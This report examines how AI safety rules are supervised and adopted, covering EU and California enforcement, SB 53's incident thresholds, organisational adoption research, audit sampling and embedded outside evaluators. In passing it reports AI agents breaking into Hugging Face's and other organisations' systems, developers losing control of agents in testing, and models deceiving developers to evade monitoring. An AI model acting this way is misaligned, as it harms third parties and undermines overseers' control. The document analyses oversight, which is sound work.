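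To evaluate a model, the Commission needs access to it and a safe place to run it. Earlier in 2026, it had no right to either. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but that Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission has since begun building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with both companies about them. Until those environments work, officials will depend largely on the companies' written answers.

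### What California has done, and what SB 53 missed

California Attorney General Rob Bonta has pursued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face mostly with powers he had before SB 53. He announced a formal investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November, he sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance.

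The investigation turned up incidents the public had not known about. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not confirmed attacks. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

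Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered this attack below the reporting threshold of SB 53, its law on frontier AI incidents. The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Does the Hugging Face attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured | No; nobody has reported a death or injury |
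| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No; nobody has reported harm near the Act's scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured | OpenAI lost control, but again without a reported death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

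The first three kinds depend on harm that has already happened, and the first and third cover only physical harm to people. A model that breaks into a company's servers usually harms data, property and trust. Anthropic's incidents, in which its models entered the systems of three organisations, raise the same difficulty.

The fourth kind is the only one that can apply before anyone is hurt, and it requires that the model deceive its developer. A model that broke into a third party's systems while its developer's monitors could see it would not qualify, however serious the break-in. Whether the Hugging Face attack qualified was open to argument. The state's conclusion that it fell below the threshold therefore depends partly on how the officials who apply the law interpreted it, much as Lipsky would expect, and a court could interpret it differently.

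There is a case for a high threshold. Frontier models constantly misbehave in small ways during testing, and a duty to report every instance would give a small office more reports than it could sort. But the Hugging Face attack was serious by any ordinary standard, and a definition that leaves it out is too narrow. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that it was a mistake not to adopt his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047.

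The monitoring duty that OpenAI proposed in August comes closer to describing what happened. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes the duty as covering conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording would cover a break-in that caused no injury. But if legislators adopted a duty to monitor for such conduct without a duty to report it, the state could learn of the next attack from the news.

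SB 53 does give the state another way to learn about this kind of danger. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* notes that developers must already assess the risk of a model evading oversight while the company uses it internally. Large developers send summaries of their assessments to Cal OES, normally every three months. But a summary describes the risks a developer foresees, and it might not mention what happened in July.

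### What a supervisor can learn from published documents

A supervisor can sort duties by whether the published documents alone would show if a company complied. The table applies this test to the main duties above.

| Duty | Are published documents enough? | What else the supervisor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, if the company is clearly large enough for the law to apply | For borderline companies, records of computing use and revenue |
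| Publish a report with each new model | Yes for a new model; often no for an update | Records of what the update changed |
| Publish a summary of training content | Only to see whether one exists | Training records, to check that it is accurate |
| Audit a hiring tool and notify applicants | Only if the employer admits to using a covered tool | Records of how it weighs the score; interviews with recruiters |
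| Comply with its own framework | Rarely | Test logs and the record of the release decision |
| Report critical safety incidents on time | No | Monitoring logs; the staff who first noticed |
| Assess the risks of internal use | No | The full assessment; logs of how staff use the model |
| Run an anonymous reporting channel | No | Confidential conversations with staff |
| Test a model well enough to reveal dangerous abilities | Partly | Access to the model, and people who can test it |

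Overloaded officials will tend to supervise the duties near the top of the table, because they can do it from a desk. The EU's requests about training content began this way, since anyone could see which companies had not published a summary. Starting there is fine, but a supervisor who never gets further down the table will learn little about the duties that matter most for safety, and companies will have good reason to put their effort into documents.

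Even the first row can produce null compliance. OpenAI clearly trains frontier models, but a smaller company training a model close to the threshold of 10²⁶ operations calculates the figure itself. If it publishes no framework, outsiders can't tell whether it stayed below the threshold or ignored the law. A short signed statement of the computing used, which the supervisor could check against the company's records, would remove much of the doubt.

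Hiring an auditor does not by itself solve the access problem. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that New York City's rules left auditors to work out how to get access to the software, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who sees only the figures the employer supplies is little better placed than a member of the public. A law that requires audits should therefore specify which records and systems the auditor may see.

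Some facts are known only to a company's staff. A log can record when an alert went off, but it may not show that an engineer saw it, worried about it and was told to carry on. She is more likely to talk to an official if the law protects her, but SB 53 protects only some employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An official who relies on whistleblowers should find out which teams the law doesn't protect and ask the company directly about those teams' work.

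In California, getting records from an unwilling company requires a subpoena, and the process can be slow. When Bonta sued in November, four months after the attack on Hugging Face, his office told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI still had not answered its detailed questions about the incidents.

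## What slows adoption and what speeds it

Whether a requirement becomes routine depends partly on supervision, but also on managers, the powers of safety staff, the time people have, competitors and the wording of the rule. Researchers have tested some of these factors far better than others, and have done most of that testing outside AI.

### Managers' support and staff values

In *The Challenge of Innovation Implementation* (1996), Katherine Klein and Joann Sorra set out an influential theory of why organisations so often get little from the technologies they buy or the programmes they announce. They pointed to climate, which is whether staff believe that managers expect, support and reward the new way of working, and to fit, which is whether that way of working agrees with what staff value.

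When an organization expects and rewards a safety practice that doesn't fit its staff's values, staff tend to do only what someone checks. When the practice fits their values but the organization does little to encourage it, a few enthusiasts do the work until a deadline gets in the way. For instance, evaluators who worry about biological weapons might run a careful test for two releases, then give up when their manager praises only the people who shipped on time.

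*Innovation Implementation* (Klein and Knight, 2005) reviews the evidence on how organisations put innovations into use. Klein and two colleagues followed 39 factories that were installing the same kind of planning software. Factories with more and better training, technical help and rewards succeeded more often, and no single measure was essential. Use of the software was also predicted by climate, meaning staff's shared sense of how much the change matters to their organisation. *Implementing computer technology*, by Holahan, Aronson and colleagues, reports strong support for the theory in 69 schools, where climate predicted the use of computers for science teaching. *Innovation implementation effectiveness*, by Sawang and Unsworth, found in 135 organisations that policies such as training worked through climate, which suggests that they help partly by convincing staff that managers are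 serious.

These studies are less relevant to safety requirements than they appear. Planning software is meant to help its users, whereas a safety test usually slows down the people who run it and mainly protects other people. Staff may also rate their managers more highly because a change went well. And people who agree with a change can still find it hard to carry out. Klein and Knight describe doctors and nurses who believed diabetes patients should have more control over their own care, but who struggled to stop acting as the expert.

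In the heart-surgery study by Edmondson and colleagues, success was associated with coaching by the surgeon and not with support from senior managers, which is evidence against relying on senior managers. Staff probably pay most attention to the boss they work with every day. At an AI developer, a launch manager who postpones one release because a test is missing may do more to speed adoption than several messages from the chief executive.

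Klein and Knight quote advice that managers should back a change wholeheartedly whatever their reservations, because staff will otherwise wait for it to go away. This advice is risky for safety requirements. A manager who hides her doubts about a test of whether a model could help someone build weapons may be hiding a means–ends gap, where the test is run as required but doesn't achieve its purpose. She can insist that everyone run the test on every release and still say openly that she wants a better one.

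### The authority to stop work

Safety staff who can only advise have to persuade busy colleagues at every release. If they can stop a release, their colleagues have a reason to plan for safety testing from the start.

The evidence on what slows or speeds adoption comes mostly from individual cases. In the English intensive-care unit that changed most, a nurse could interrupt a consultant. Kroll and colleagues conclude from past disasters that organisations need senior safety roles and should reward habitual critics ("curmudgeons"). But a study of disasters can't show how many organisations failed despite having senior safety staff, or avoided harm without them.

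Some technology companies have tried review boards modelled on the committees that approve research on human subjects. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It reports that such boards are rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process. A board with these weaknesses takes up staff time without changing which models the company releases.

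Formal authority can also go unused. Someone whose promotion depends on the launch manager will hesitate to stop a launch. An owner can judge whether the authority is real by asking when someone last used it and what happened to that person afterwards.

### Spare time and money

New practices usually take up staff time before they bring any benefit. Klein and Knight describe a study of a large American carmaker that introduced two improvement programmes, one to reduce stocks of half-finished goods and the other to speed up product development. Performance got worse at first. Managers who demand normal output during such a decline leave staff too little time to learn the new method, so performance may never improve.

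Suppose a new test takes each evaluator six hours a week, or 36 hours over a six-week release cycle, which is nearly a full working week. If the manager doesn't cancel something else, the evaluators will choose what to drop, and the newest duty is often the easiest choice because nobody relies on it yet.

Shortages of time and staff are among the most common complaints in the AI studies. More than 120 of the 161 mention that companies give responsible-AI work, such as testing a system for bias, a lower priority than other development. Deng and colleagues describe understaffed teams working to product teams' deadlines, and staff who had time only for superficial tests. Start-ups had the most trouble.

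A bigger budget does not necessarily solve the problem. In the factory study, money helped indirectly, by paying for better training and support. The successful heart-surgery hospitals did not differ from the others in resources. Large technology companies report shortages too, because their leaders tend to put new posts into product and model development. Adoption seems to depend on whether someone has set aside staff time for the new duty and can defend that time when a launch is late.

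### Competitors and customers

Competition slows adoption by making delay expensive. Kroll and colleagues argue that organisations often see safety work as adding cost and delaying projects, so they have an incentive to focus on making the product do more. Kroll and colleagues blame business pressure for Boeing's decision to suppress many safety activities on the 737 MAX-8.

The chemical industry shows that competitors can also share an interest in safety. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how American chemical companies lost the public's trust in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between companies, so an accident at a careless company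 also hurt the others. A producer as large as DuPont had enough at stake to gain from a common safety programme even if smaller companies contributed little.

Frontier developers are few and well known, so each has a similar stake in what the others do. Customers can also speed adoption. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which work on explaining a model's decisions won support inside companies once customers asked for it.

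A company protecting its reputation has most reason to improve what outsiders can see. Some studies in the review describe companies that used fairness tools mainly for public relations. Competition can therefore speed up the publication of a company's safety framework while slowing the testing the company committed to in it.

### A clear rule

If a rule is vague, every team has to work out what it means, and a team in a hurry will probably choose the interpretation that requires the least work. More than 100 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that guidance and tools were too abstract for everyday AI work. A survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that companies struggled to use published guidelines, largely because the guidelines did not match the stages of development.

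One remedy is to write the procedure with the people who will use it. Nineteen of the 161 studies proposed tools for a particular application, field or stage of work, and many involved practitioners in the design. In one, developers and compliance specialists helped design a form for assessing an AI system's effects. Users praised the form for being practical and matching the EU's AI Act, but their praise is weaker evidence that it works than a decision changed by using it would be.

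A detailed rule can still be ineffective. Responsible Care, the chemical companies' programme, had six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, but not by any particular amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. xAI set a numerical limit on dishonesty, but which models it covered was open to dispute.

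A clear rule for a weapons test would state which models it covers, what the evaluators must do and which result blocks a release. A more precise rule will need updating sooner as models change, so the developer also has to decide who may revise it.

### Outside monitoring

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the American industry's output, created Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for poor performance when King and Lenox wrote.

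King and Lenox used the programme to test two predictions. Many economists expected careless companies to join for the reputation and then do little. Other scholars thought that meetings, embarrassment in front of other chief executives and shared advice could change companies' conduct without formal penalties. King and Lenox compared members with chemical companies outside the programme and found no sign that membership had sped up environmental improvement. They concluded that industry self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

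Companies chose whether to join the association, so members may have differed from outsiders in ways the comparison missed. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry was also getting cleaner overall, which Lenox attributed to public pressure and greater efficiency. The study found that the programme did not add to this improvement. The industry replied in the same article that it had since modernised its management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification.

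Early AI safety frameworks resembled the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, in that companies wrote their own promises and mostly judged for themselves whether they had kept them. By contrast, the American nuclear industry's own association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice passed its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Companies respond more to pressure from their peers when a regulator may act on what those peers find.

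Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act to learn when companies keep a promise to regulate themselves. Some of the facilities had promised to look for and disclose their own violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a history of poor compliance were much less likely to do so. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

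In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky concludes that regulators' attention matters more than their threats, but also quotes another scholar, Salzman, who points to plenty of evidence that big penalties improve compliance. Both views can be right, because a company may obey a specific rule to avoid a fine and still need regular attention from regulators before it will look for problems that nobody else knows about.

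Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that, on average, facilities that promised to police themselves went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators reduced their scrutiny of those facilities. It found strong evidence of both effects among facilities with clean records, but none among those with a history of problems. A promise therefore seems to be a useful signal only from a company that has already behaved well.

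Facilities chose whether to make these promises, so the ones that kept them may have intended to improve anyway. Toxic releases are also easier to measure than a model's hidden abilities. Still, the studies support basing how much AI supervisors check a company on its record rather than on the quality of its published promises. Each quarter, a supervisor could pick one promise from each developer's framework and ask for the test logs, or pick three if the developer had broken a promise in the past year.

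### How much of this concerns frontier developers?

Very little of the research on adoption directly addresses how generative AI developers put safety requirements into practice. Deng and colleagues reviewed studies published in peer-reviewed journals up to August 2025, and the great majority looked at AI that predicts or classifies rather than at generative AI. The studies also dealt more with fairness, transparency and privacy than with catastrophic risk. Deng and colleagues suggest that researchers study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind next, because these companies' speed and the high stakes may create different problems.

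The studies' methods also limit what the review can establish. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two ran controlled experiments. The studies are good evidence of what staff believe is slowing them down, but not of how much each cause contributes. Participants came mostly from Western countries, and five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, a large AI company.

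The review does report progress. Before about 2022, employees often tested for bias on their own initiative or after a public scandal. Studies since 2023 describe established procedures and specialised jobs, and in some companies good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. But more than 120 studies found that even people assigned to responsible-AI work often lacked the training for it.

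Two earlier interview studies point to similar organisational problems. Deng and colleagues cite Rakova and colleagues (2021), among other studies, for the findings that fast-moving, profit-driven companies gave responsible-AI work too few resources and that jobs in the field were insecure. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) cites the same study for the point that ethics projects must work within a company's existing structures and incentives. It also cites Ali and colleagues (2023), who described ethics staff as "ethics entrepreneurs", often only partly connected to the company's main decisions. The complaint has clearly lasted, though frustrated employees may also be more willing to give interviews.

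Frontier developers are probably short of time too, as reports of rushed testing at OpenAI suggest. They may be less indifferent to safety, since several wrote safety frameworks before any law required them to.

Staff who care about safety may still disagree about what it requires. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems used against human trafficking. They were strongly committed to their purpose, but their professions and employers shaped which problems they noticed and how they thought they should respond. At an AI developer, a biologist and a security engineer might both want a safe release but disagree about whether a weapons test was good enough. The owner needs to get that disagreement settled before passing the test becomes a condition of release.

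### What works differently in a regulator

A company's chief executive can move staff to a new duty within a week, while the head of a public agency often needs money or powers from politicians, whose priorities can change with an election. Political direction can speed up the work, as Governor Newsom's two-month deadline for new recommendations did, but it can also make officials hesitate. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, much of California's work on incident reporting could become redundant, so an official who expects this may put off building anything permanent.

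Pay limits agencies more than frontier developers, which can usually raise their offer to an engineer they badly need. Newsom's proposed budget for Cal OES came to $309,000 for each of two positions, and that money also had to cover the reporting channels. An agency can borrow specialists from universities or hire outside evaluators, but it still needs someone on its own staff who can judge their work. Some experts will accept lower pay for public work, but an agency can't count on finding them.

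Regulators also depend on companies for information. The person responsible for a requirement at an AI developer can usually open the test logs, while an official has to ask for them and may not know what to ask for. King and Lenox warned that a common industry standard can hide differences between companies, but only while outsiders can't judge what each one does. Published safety frameworks could hide the same differences from a regulator that sees nothing else. Even the European Commission, which is due to gain large powers, had to ask Anthropic for access to its Mythos model.

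Competition has little direct effect on regulators. Because no rival agency will launch first, a regulator has less reason to cut corners but also less reason to finish. Auditors and legislators have to press it to finish, as New York's State Comptroller did by repeating some of the city's reviews of hiring software.

### Is faster better?

People remain exposed to a danger until the safety requirement works, which is a strong reason to hurry. But staff can learn to fill in a form much sooner than they learn to do the work it records. Within months of adopting a surgical checklist, Ontario's hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but the death rate barely changed.

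Suppose a developer releases eight models a year (all figures here are invented). Under a quick plan, every team starts the weapons test at once, with little training, and does it properly for 40% of releases. Under a slow plan, the developer spends six months preparing without running any tests, and then does the test properly for 90% of releases.

| | Properly tested in year 1 | Properly tested in year 2 | Releases with no test at all |
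|---|---|---|---|
| Quick plan | 3.2 of 8 | 3.2 of 8 | 0 |
| Slow plan | 3.6 of 8 | 7.2 of 8 | 4, all in the first six months |

The slow plan is slightly better in the first year and far better in the second. But if one of the four untested models is the dangerous one, good testing afterwards comes too late. The quick plan would also catch up if its teams learned from their early mistakes, though this is less likely if managers see a full set of forms and think the job is finished.

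The developer can combine these plans. While the other teams train, its best evaluators can test the most capable models by hand from the first day, and it can delay a release if they aren't ready. Simple duties don't need to be introduced slowly. For example, the few people who must warn the authorities of an urgent danger within 24 hours can learn the procedure in an afternoon.

Klein and Knight list patience among the conditions for success, but without an end date, a requirement may never be fully adopted. The owner should set a date for full use at the start and report how many releases have had a proper test so far. If the law sets an earlier deadline, the company has to meet it, even if this means releasing fewer models for a while.

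### Finding the cause

Different causes can produce the same symptom, so the owner should check which cause is present before choosing a remedy. For example, more training won't help staff who know how to run a test but don't have time to run it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | How to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every form is complete, but the written reasons hardly change from one release to the next | Staff see no value in the test, or have no time for it | Watch a review; ask staff what they would drop | Revise the test with the people who run it, and cancel other work to make room |
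| The work stops when one enthusiast is away | Weak support from managers | See whether anyone's performance targets include it | Add it to the targets, appoint a deputy, and have the launch manager ask for the results |
| Safety staff object and the release goes ahead anyway | They have no authority to stop work | Find the last objection that changed a launch | Give a named person the power to stop a release, and send written reasons for any override to the board |
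| Someone has the power to stop work but never uses it | Fear for their career, or no case that called for it | Review the closest cases; talk to the person in confidence | Take their pay and promotion out of the launch manager's hands |
| Tests get shorter as the launch approaches | Managers set the launch date before planning the tests | Compare planned and actual testing days for three releases | Work out the launch date from the time the tests need |
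| Teams apply the same rule differently | Unclear wording | Give three teams the same invented case | Publish worked examples and amend the rule |
| Staff follow the rule, but the problem persists | The rule prescribes an activity that does not produce the result | Compare test results with later incidents | Change the test; stricter enforcement won't help |
| The company always gives itself good marks | No outsider checks the work | Have an outsider repeat a sample of the reviews | Make outside sampling regular, with more of it for companies with poor records |
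| Output falls soon after the new duty starts | The ordinary cost of learning | See whether each review takes less time than the one before | Lower other targets until an agreed date |
| A regulator receives reports but asks no questions | Too few experts, or doubtful political backing | Count the reports that an expert has read | Fund the posts, borrow specialists, and get written priorities from whoever directs the agency |

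## Checking whether practice matches what was announced

Suppose a developer announced a year ago that no large training run would start until the head of safety had approved it, and the board now wants to know whether this is happening. Someone has to compare the promise with what happened on particular days, because the policy document and the head of safety's assurance that everyone follows it aren't enough to establish this.

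### Checking one claim

A check works best on one claim at a time.

1. Choose a claim and word it so that it could turn out to be false. "We take safety seriously during training" can't fail. "The head of safety approved each of last year's 60 large training runs before it started" can.
2. Write down which record or behaviour would show that the claim is true. In this case it is an approval dated earlier than the run's first entry in the computing logs. An approval dated an hour later counts as a failure, even if everyone agrees that the run was harmless.
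3. Draw a sample. The auditor picks the runs herself, from a list that she has built from the computing logs. A list of approval requests would leave out any run that nobody submitted.
4. Interview the people who do the work, one at a time and without their managers. "Who approved the run on 14 March, and what did they ask you?" is a better question than "Do you always get approval?", which invites the standard description.
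5. Test whether the practice reduces the risk. The head of safety may be signing every request within two minutes. With the board's agreement, the auditor could slip her ten old requests, two of them altered to leave out a safeguard, and see whether she notices.

The middle three steps check for a policy–practice gap, and the last checks for a means–ends gap. If the head of safety approves all ten requests, the company has kept its promise but gained very little safety from it.

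Auditors often skip the last step because it is the hardest, and nobody yet knows how to do it well for tests of AI models. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to make results meaningful outside the test setting. An auditor can at least repeat a developer's test with more attempts and better tools to see whether the result changes.

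A reviewer should start with a requirement that staff have a strong reason to skip when a launch is close, even if another requirement is better documented and easier to check.

### What a clean sample shows

The auditor checks a random sample of 20 of the 60 training runs and finds that the head of safety approved all 20 in time. Several of the other 40 could still lack approval.

Suppose that 6 of the 60 runs lacked it. The sample comes out clean only if all 6 are among the 40 runs that the auditor did not check. The chance that the first one is among them is 40 in 60. If it is, 39 unchecked places remain among 59 runs, so the chance for the next is 39 in 59, and so on:

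(40/60) × (39/59) × (38/58) × (37/57) × (36/56) × (35/55) ≈ 0.077

With 6 approvals missing, the auditor would still see a clean sample about 7.7% of the time. With 7 missing, we multiply by another factor, 34/54, and the chance falls to about 4.8%. By the usual 95% standard, she can rule out 7 or more missing approvals but not 6, so up to a tenth of the runs may have started without approval.

The same calculation shows how much she would gain by checking more runs.

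| Runs checked, all approved | Most that could still lack approval, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 14 |
| 20 | 6 |
| 30 | 4 |
| 38 | 2 |
| 47 | 1 |
| 60 | 0 |

If she finds one unapproved run among the 20, the limit rises from 6 to 11. She should then pause the count and find out how that run started.

These figures hold only if she chose the runs at random from a complete list. If the company chose them, the calculation is invalid. She can also check the runs most likely to have gone wrong, such as those in the week before a launch, but she should keep them out of the random sample and report them separately.

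A sample is also a poor way to find a single dangerous exception. If one of the 60 runs lacked approval, a sample of 20 would have a two-thirds chance of missing it. With only 60 signatures to look up, the auditor should check them all. Sampling is worth the uncertainty when each check takes a lot of work, such as interviewing four people or repeating a week of tests.

### Scoring what companies publish

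Most published assessments of AI companies score what the companies have written and don't sample their work. Outsiders can score written material without permission.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria include whether a framework specifies how much risk the company will accept and who is responsible for each risk. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving lower scores for "we may consider" than for "we will". Two colleagues reviewed all the scores.

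Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately set the benchmark above current industry practice. They calculated that a company copying the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, which is a better guide to what is feasible.

The gap between the best commitments and the typical ones was widest in governance, where the best reached 75% and the median was 20%. Companies could copy much of what they lack in governance from banks and airlines. In risk analysis, even the best commitments added up to only 39%, perhaps because nobody has worked out the methods yet.

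The frameworks were especially weak on checking. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic committed to an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the review would not look for a means–ends gap.

A framework's score doesn't show whether the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed to sharing evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. The score also doesn't show whether a commitment is sensible, since a company can earn marks for a clearly defined threshold that is far too high. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons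 for every score, so readers can check G42's marks.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, came closer to measuring conduct by scoring what companies said they had done. In 2023 the White House obtained eight promises from 15 companies, and Apple signed up the following year. The researchers turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal its models. Two of them answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

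The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A "no" meant only that the researchers had found no evidence that a company kept its promise. Like the missing notices in New York's null compliance, it doesn't prove a failure to comply. Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, but a company might protect its weights well and have good reason not to disclose how. The average for that promise is also uncertain, because the paper reports 17% in its summary and 23% in its results. The difference comes from Palantir's score, which is zero in one place and full marks in the other.

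A "yes" could be just as uninformative. Eight of the fourteen companies that got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images made no models that produce either. The study also has no baseline, so it can't show whether the promises changed anything or whether OpenAI, for example, would have scored 83% without them.

The *AI Safety Index* uses a wider range of evidence, including lawsuits, press reports and safety benchmarks run by other researchers as well as company documents and survey answers. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The broader evidence affects the ranking, as Meta is well behind Google DeepMind in the Index even though Meta's framework scored slightly higher in the study of documents.

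The Index is most useful where it compares a company's policy with its record. For example, the reviewers thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company. They also used a survey answer in which OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

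The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and individual grades are confidential, so a company can't tell exactly why it didn't get a better grade. Two indicators are odd measures of safety. They record whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement against superintelligence that the institute had organised.

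A company can raise its score in all of these assessments by writing more, so a higher score is weak evidence that anyone's work has changed. More writing may still be worth encouraging, since outsiders can hold a company to a published promise.

### Asking Boeing's employees

A review of Boeing shows what investigators can learn by also talking to staff. In 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture and its safety management system, the procedures by which a company is supposed to find, report and deal with hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration published the panel's report in February 2024.

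The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and found that the written procedures reflected the international and American frameworks for such systems. A study that scored only documents would have rated Boeing quite well. But the panel also conducted more than 250 interviews, examined seven surveys and met employees at six of the company's sites.

Many employees could not show that they knew what the safety management system was for or how it worked. The panel found that the procedures and training were complicated and kept changing, which confused people, especially across sites and groups of staff. It also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture, and it doubted whether the company's reporting channels protected the people who used them against retaliation.

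The comparison is limited because an employee can follow a good procedure without knowing what its designers call it, and the panel did not measure whether confused teams built worse aircraft. Still, staff are unlikely to follow a procedure they don't know exists, and an investigator can find out in an afternoon whether they know about it.

An AI developer could copy the method with little effort. Someone from outside the safety team could ask twenty engineers what they would do if they noticed a model hiding its actions from the company's monitoring. If the policy requires engineers to call the incident team at once, but eleven of them would wait to mention it at the next weekly meeting, the company has found the problem before a real incident starts the 15-day reporting period.

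### How much an outside auditor should see

Boeing's panel had the backing of Congress, but outsiders can usually see only as much of an AI company as the company allows. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary users. They propose an auditing profession for frontier developers, with independent experts who would examine confidential material and publish their conclusions. Private organisations would do the audits because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. Public authorities would set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors.

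The proposal sorts audits into four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can do | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model, with some safeguards switched off; interviews with key staff | Run independent tests for dangerous abilities on one system | Possible now |
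| 2, moderate | Months or longer; test logs, computing records, records of decisions; staff across the company | Repeat a sample of the company's tests; compare decisions with policy | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to every model | Examine any area of concern, with extensive continuous monitoring | Not yet feasible |
| 4, very high | Continuous; a full picture of models, computing hardware and management | Detect deliberate deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

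Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. An auditor at level 1 can test a model, but she couldn't check the approvals for 60 training runs, because she wouldn't see the computing logs or decision records. Even at level 2, she is better able to catch mistakes than fraud.

They also argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the rest. A developer might have strict controls on its public chatbot and looser ones on an internal version with access to more tools. It might also relax a filter two weeks after the audit, making the report out of date. They therefore want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions no longer hold.

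The lead author runs an institute set up to promote this kind of auditing, and several co-authors work for evaluators that could be hired to do it. These interests are a reason for caution about the paper's claims on how many audits the industry needs. They matter less for its argument about access, which anyone can test by asking what a given auditor was allowed to see.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

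Developers began to offer outside evaluators more access in autumn 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with roughly the access an employee has, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. At the end of the month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

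Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six people from METR had started work in its offices, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They have company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to black out passages in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

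OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out the terms, which are mostly narrower.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Levels of risk, incidents and the company's practices | No access to customer data or legal advice, and usually none to the design of the models |
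| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | One training run; a narrower study than METR had proposed |
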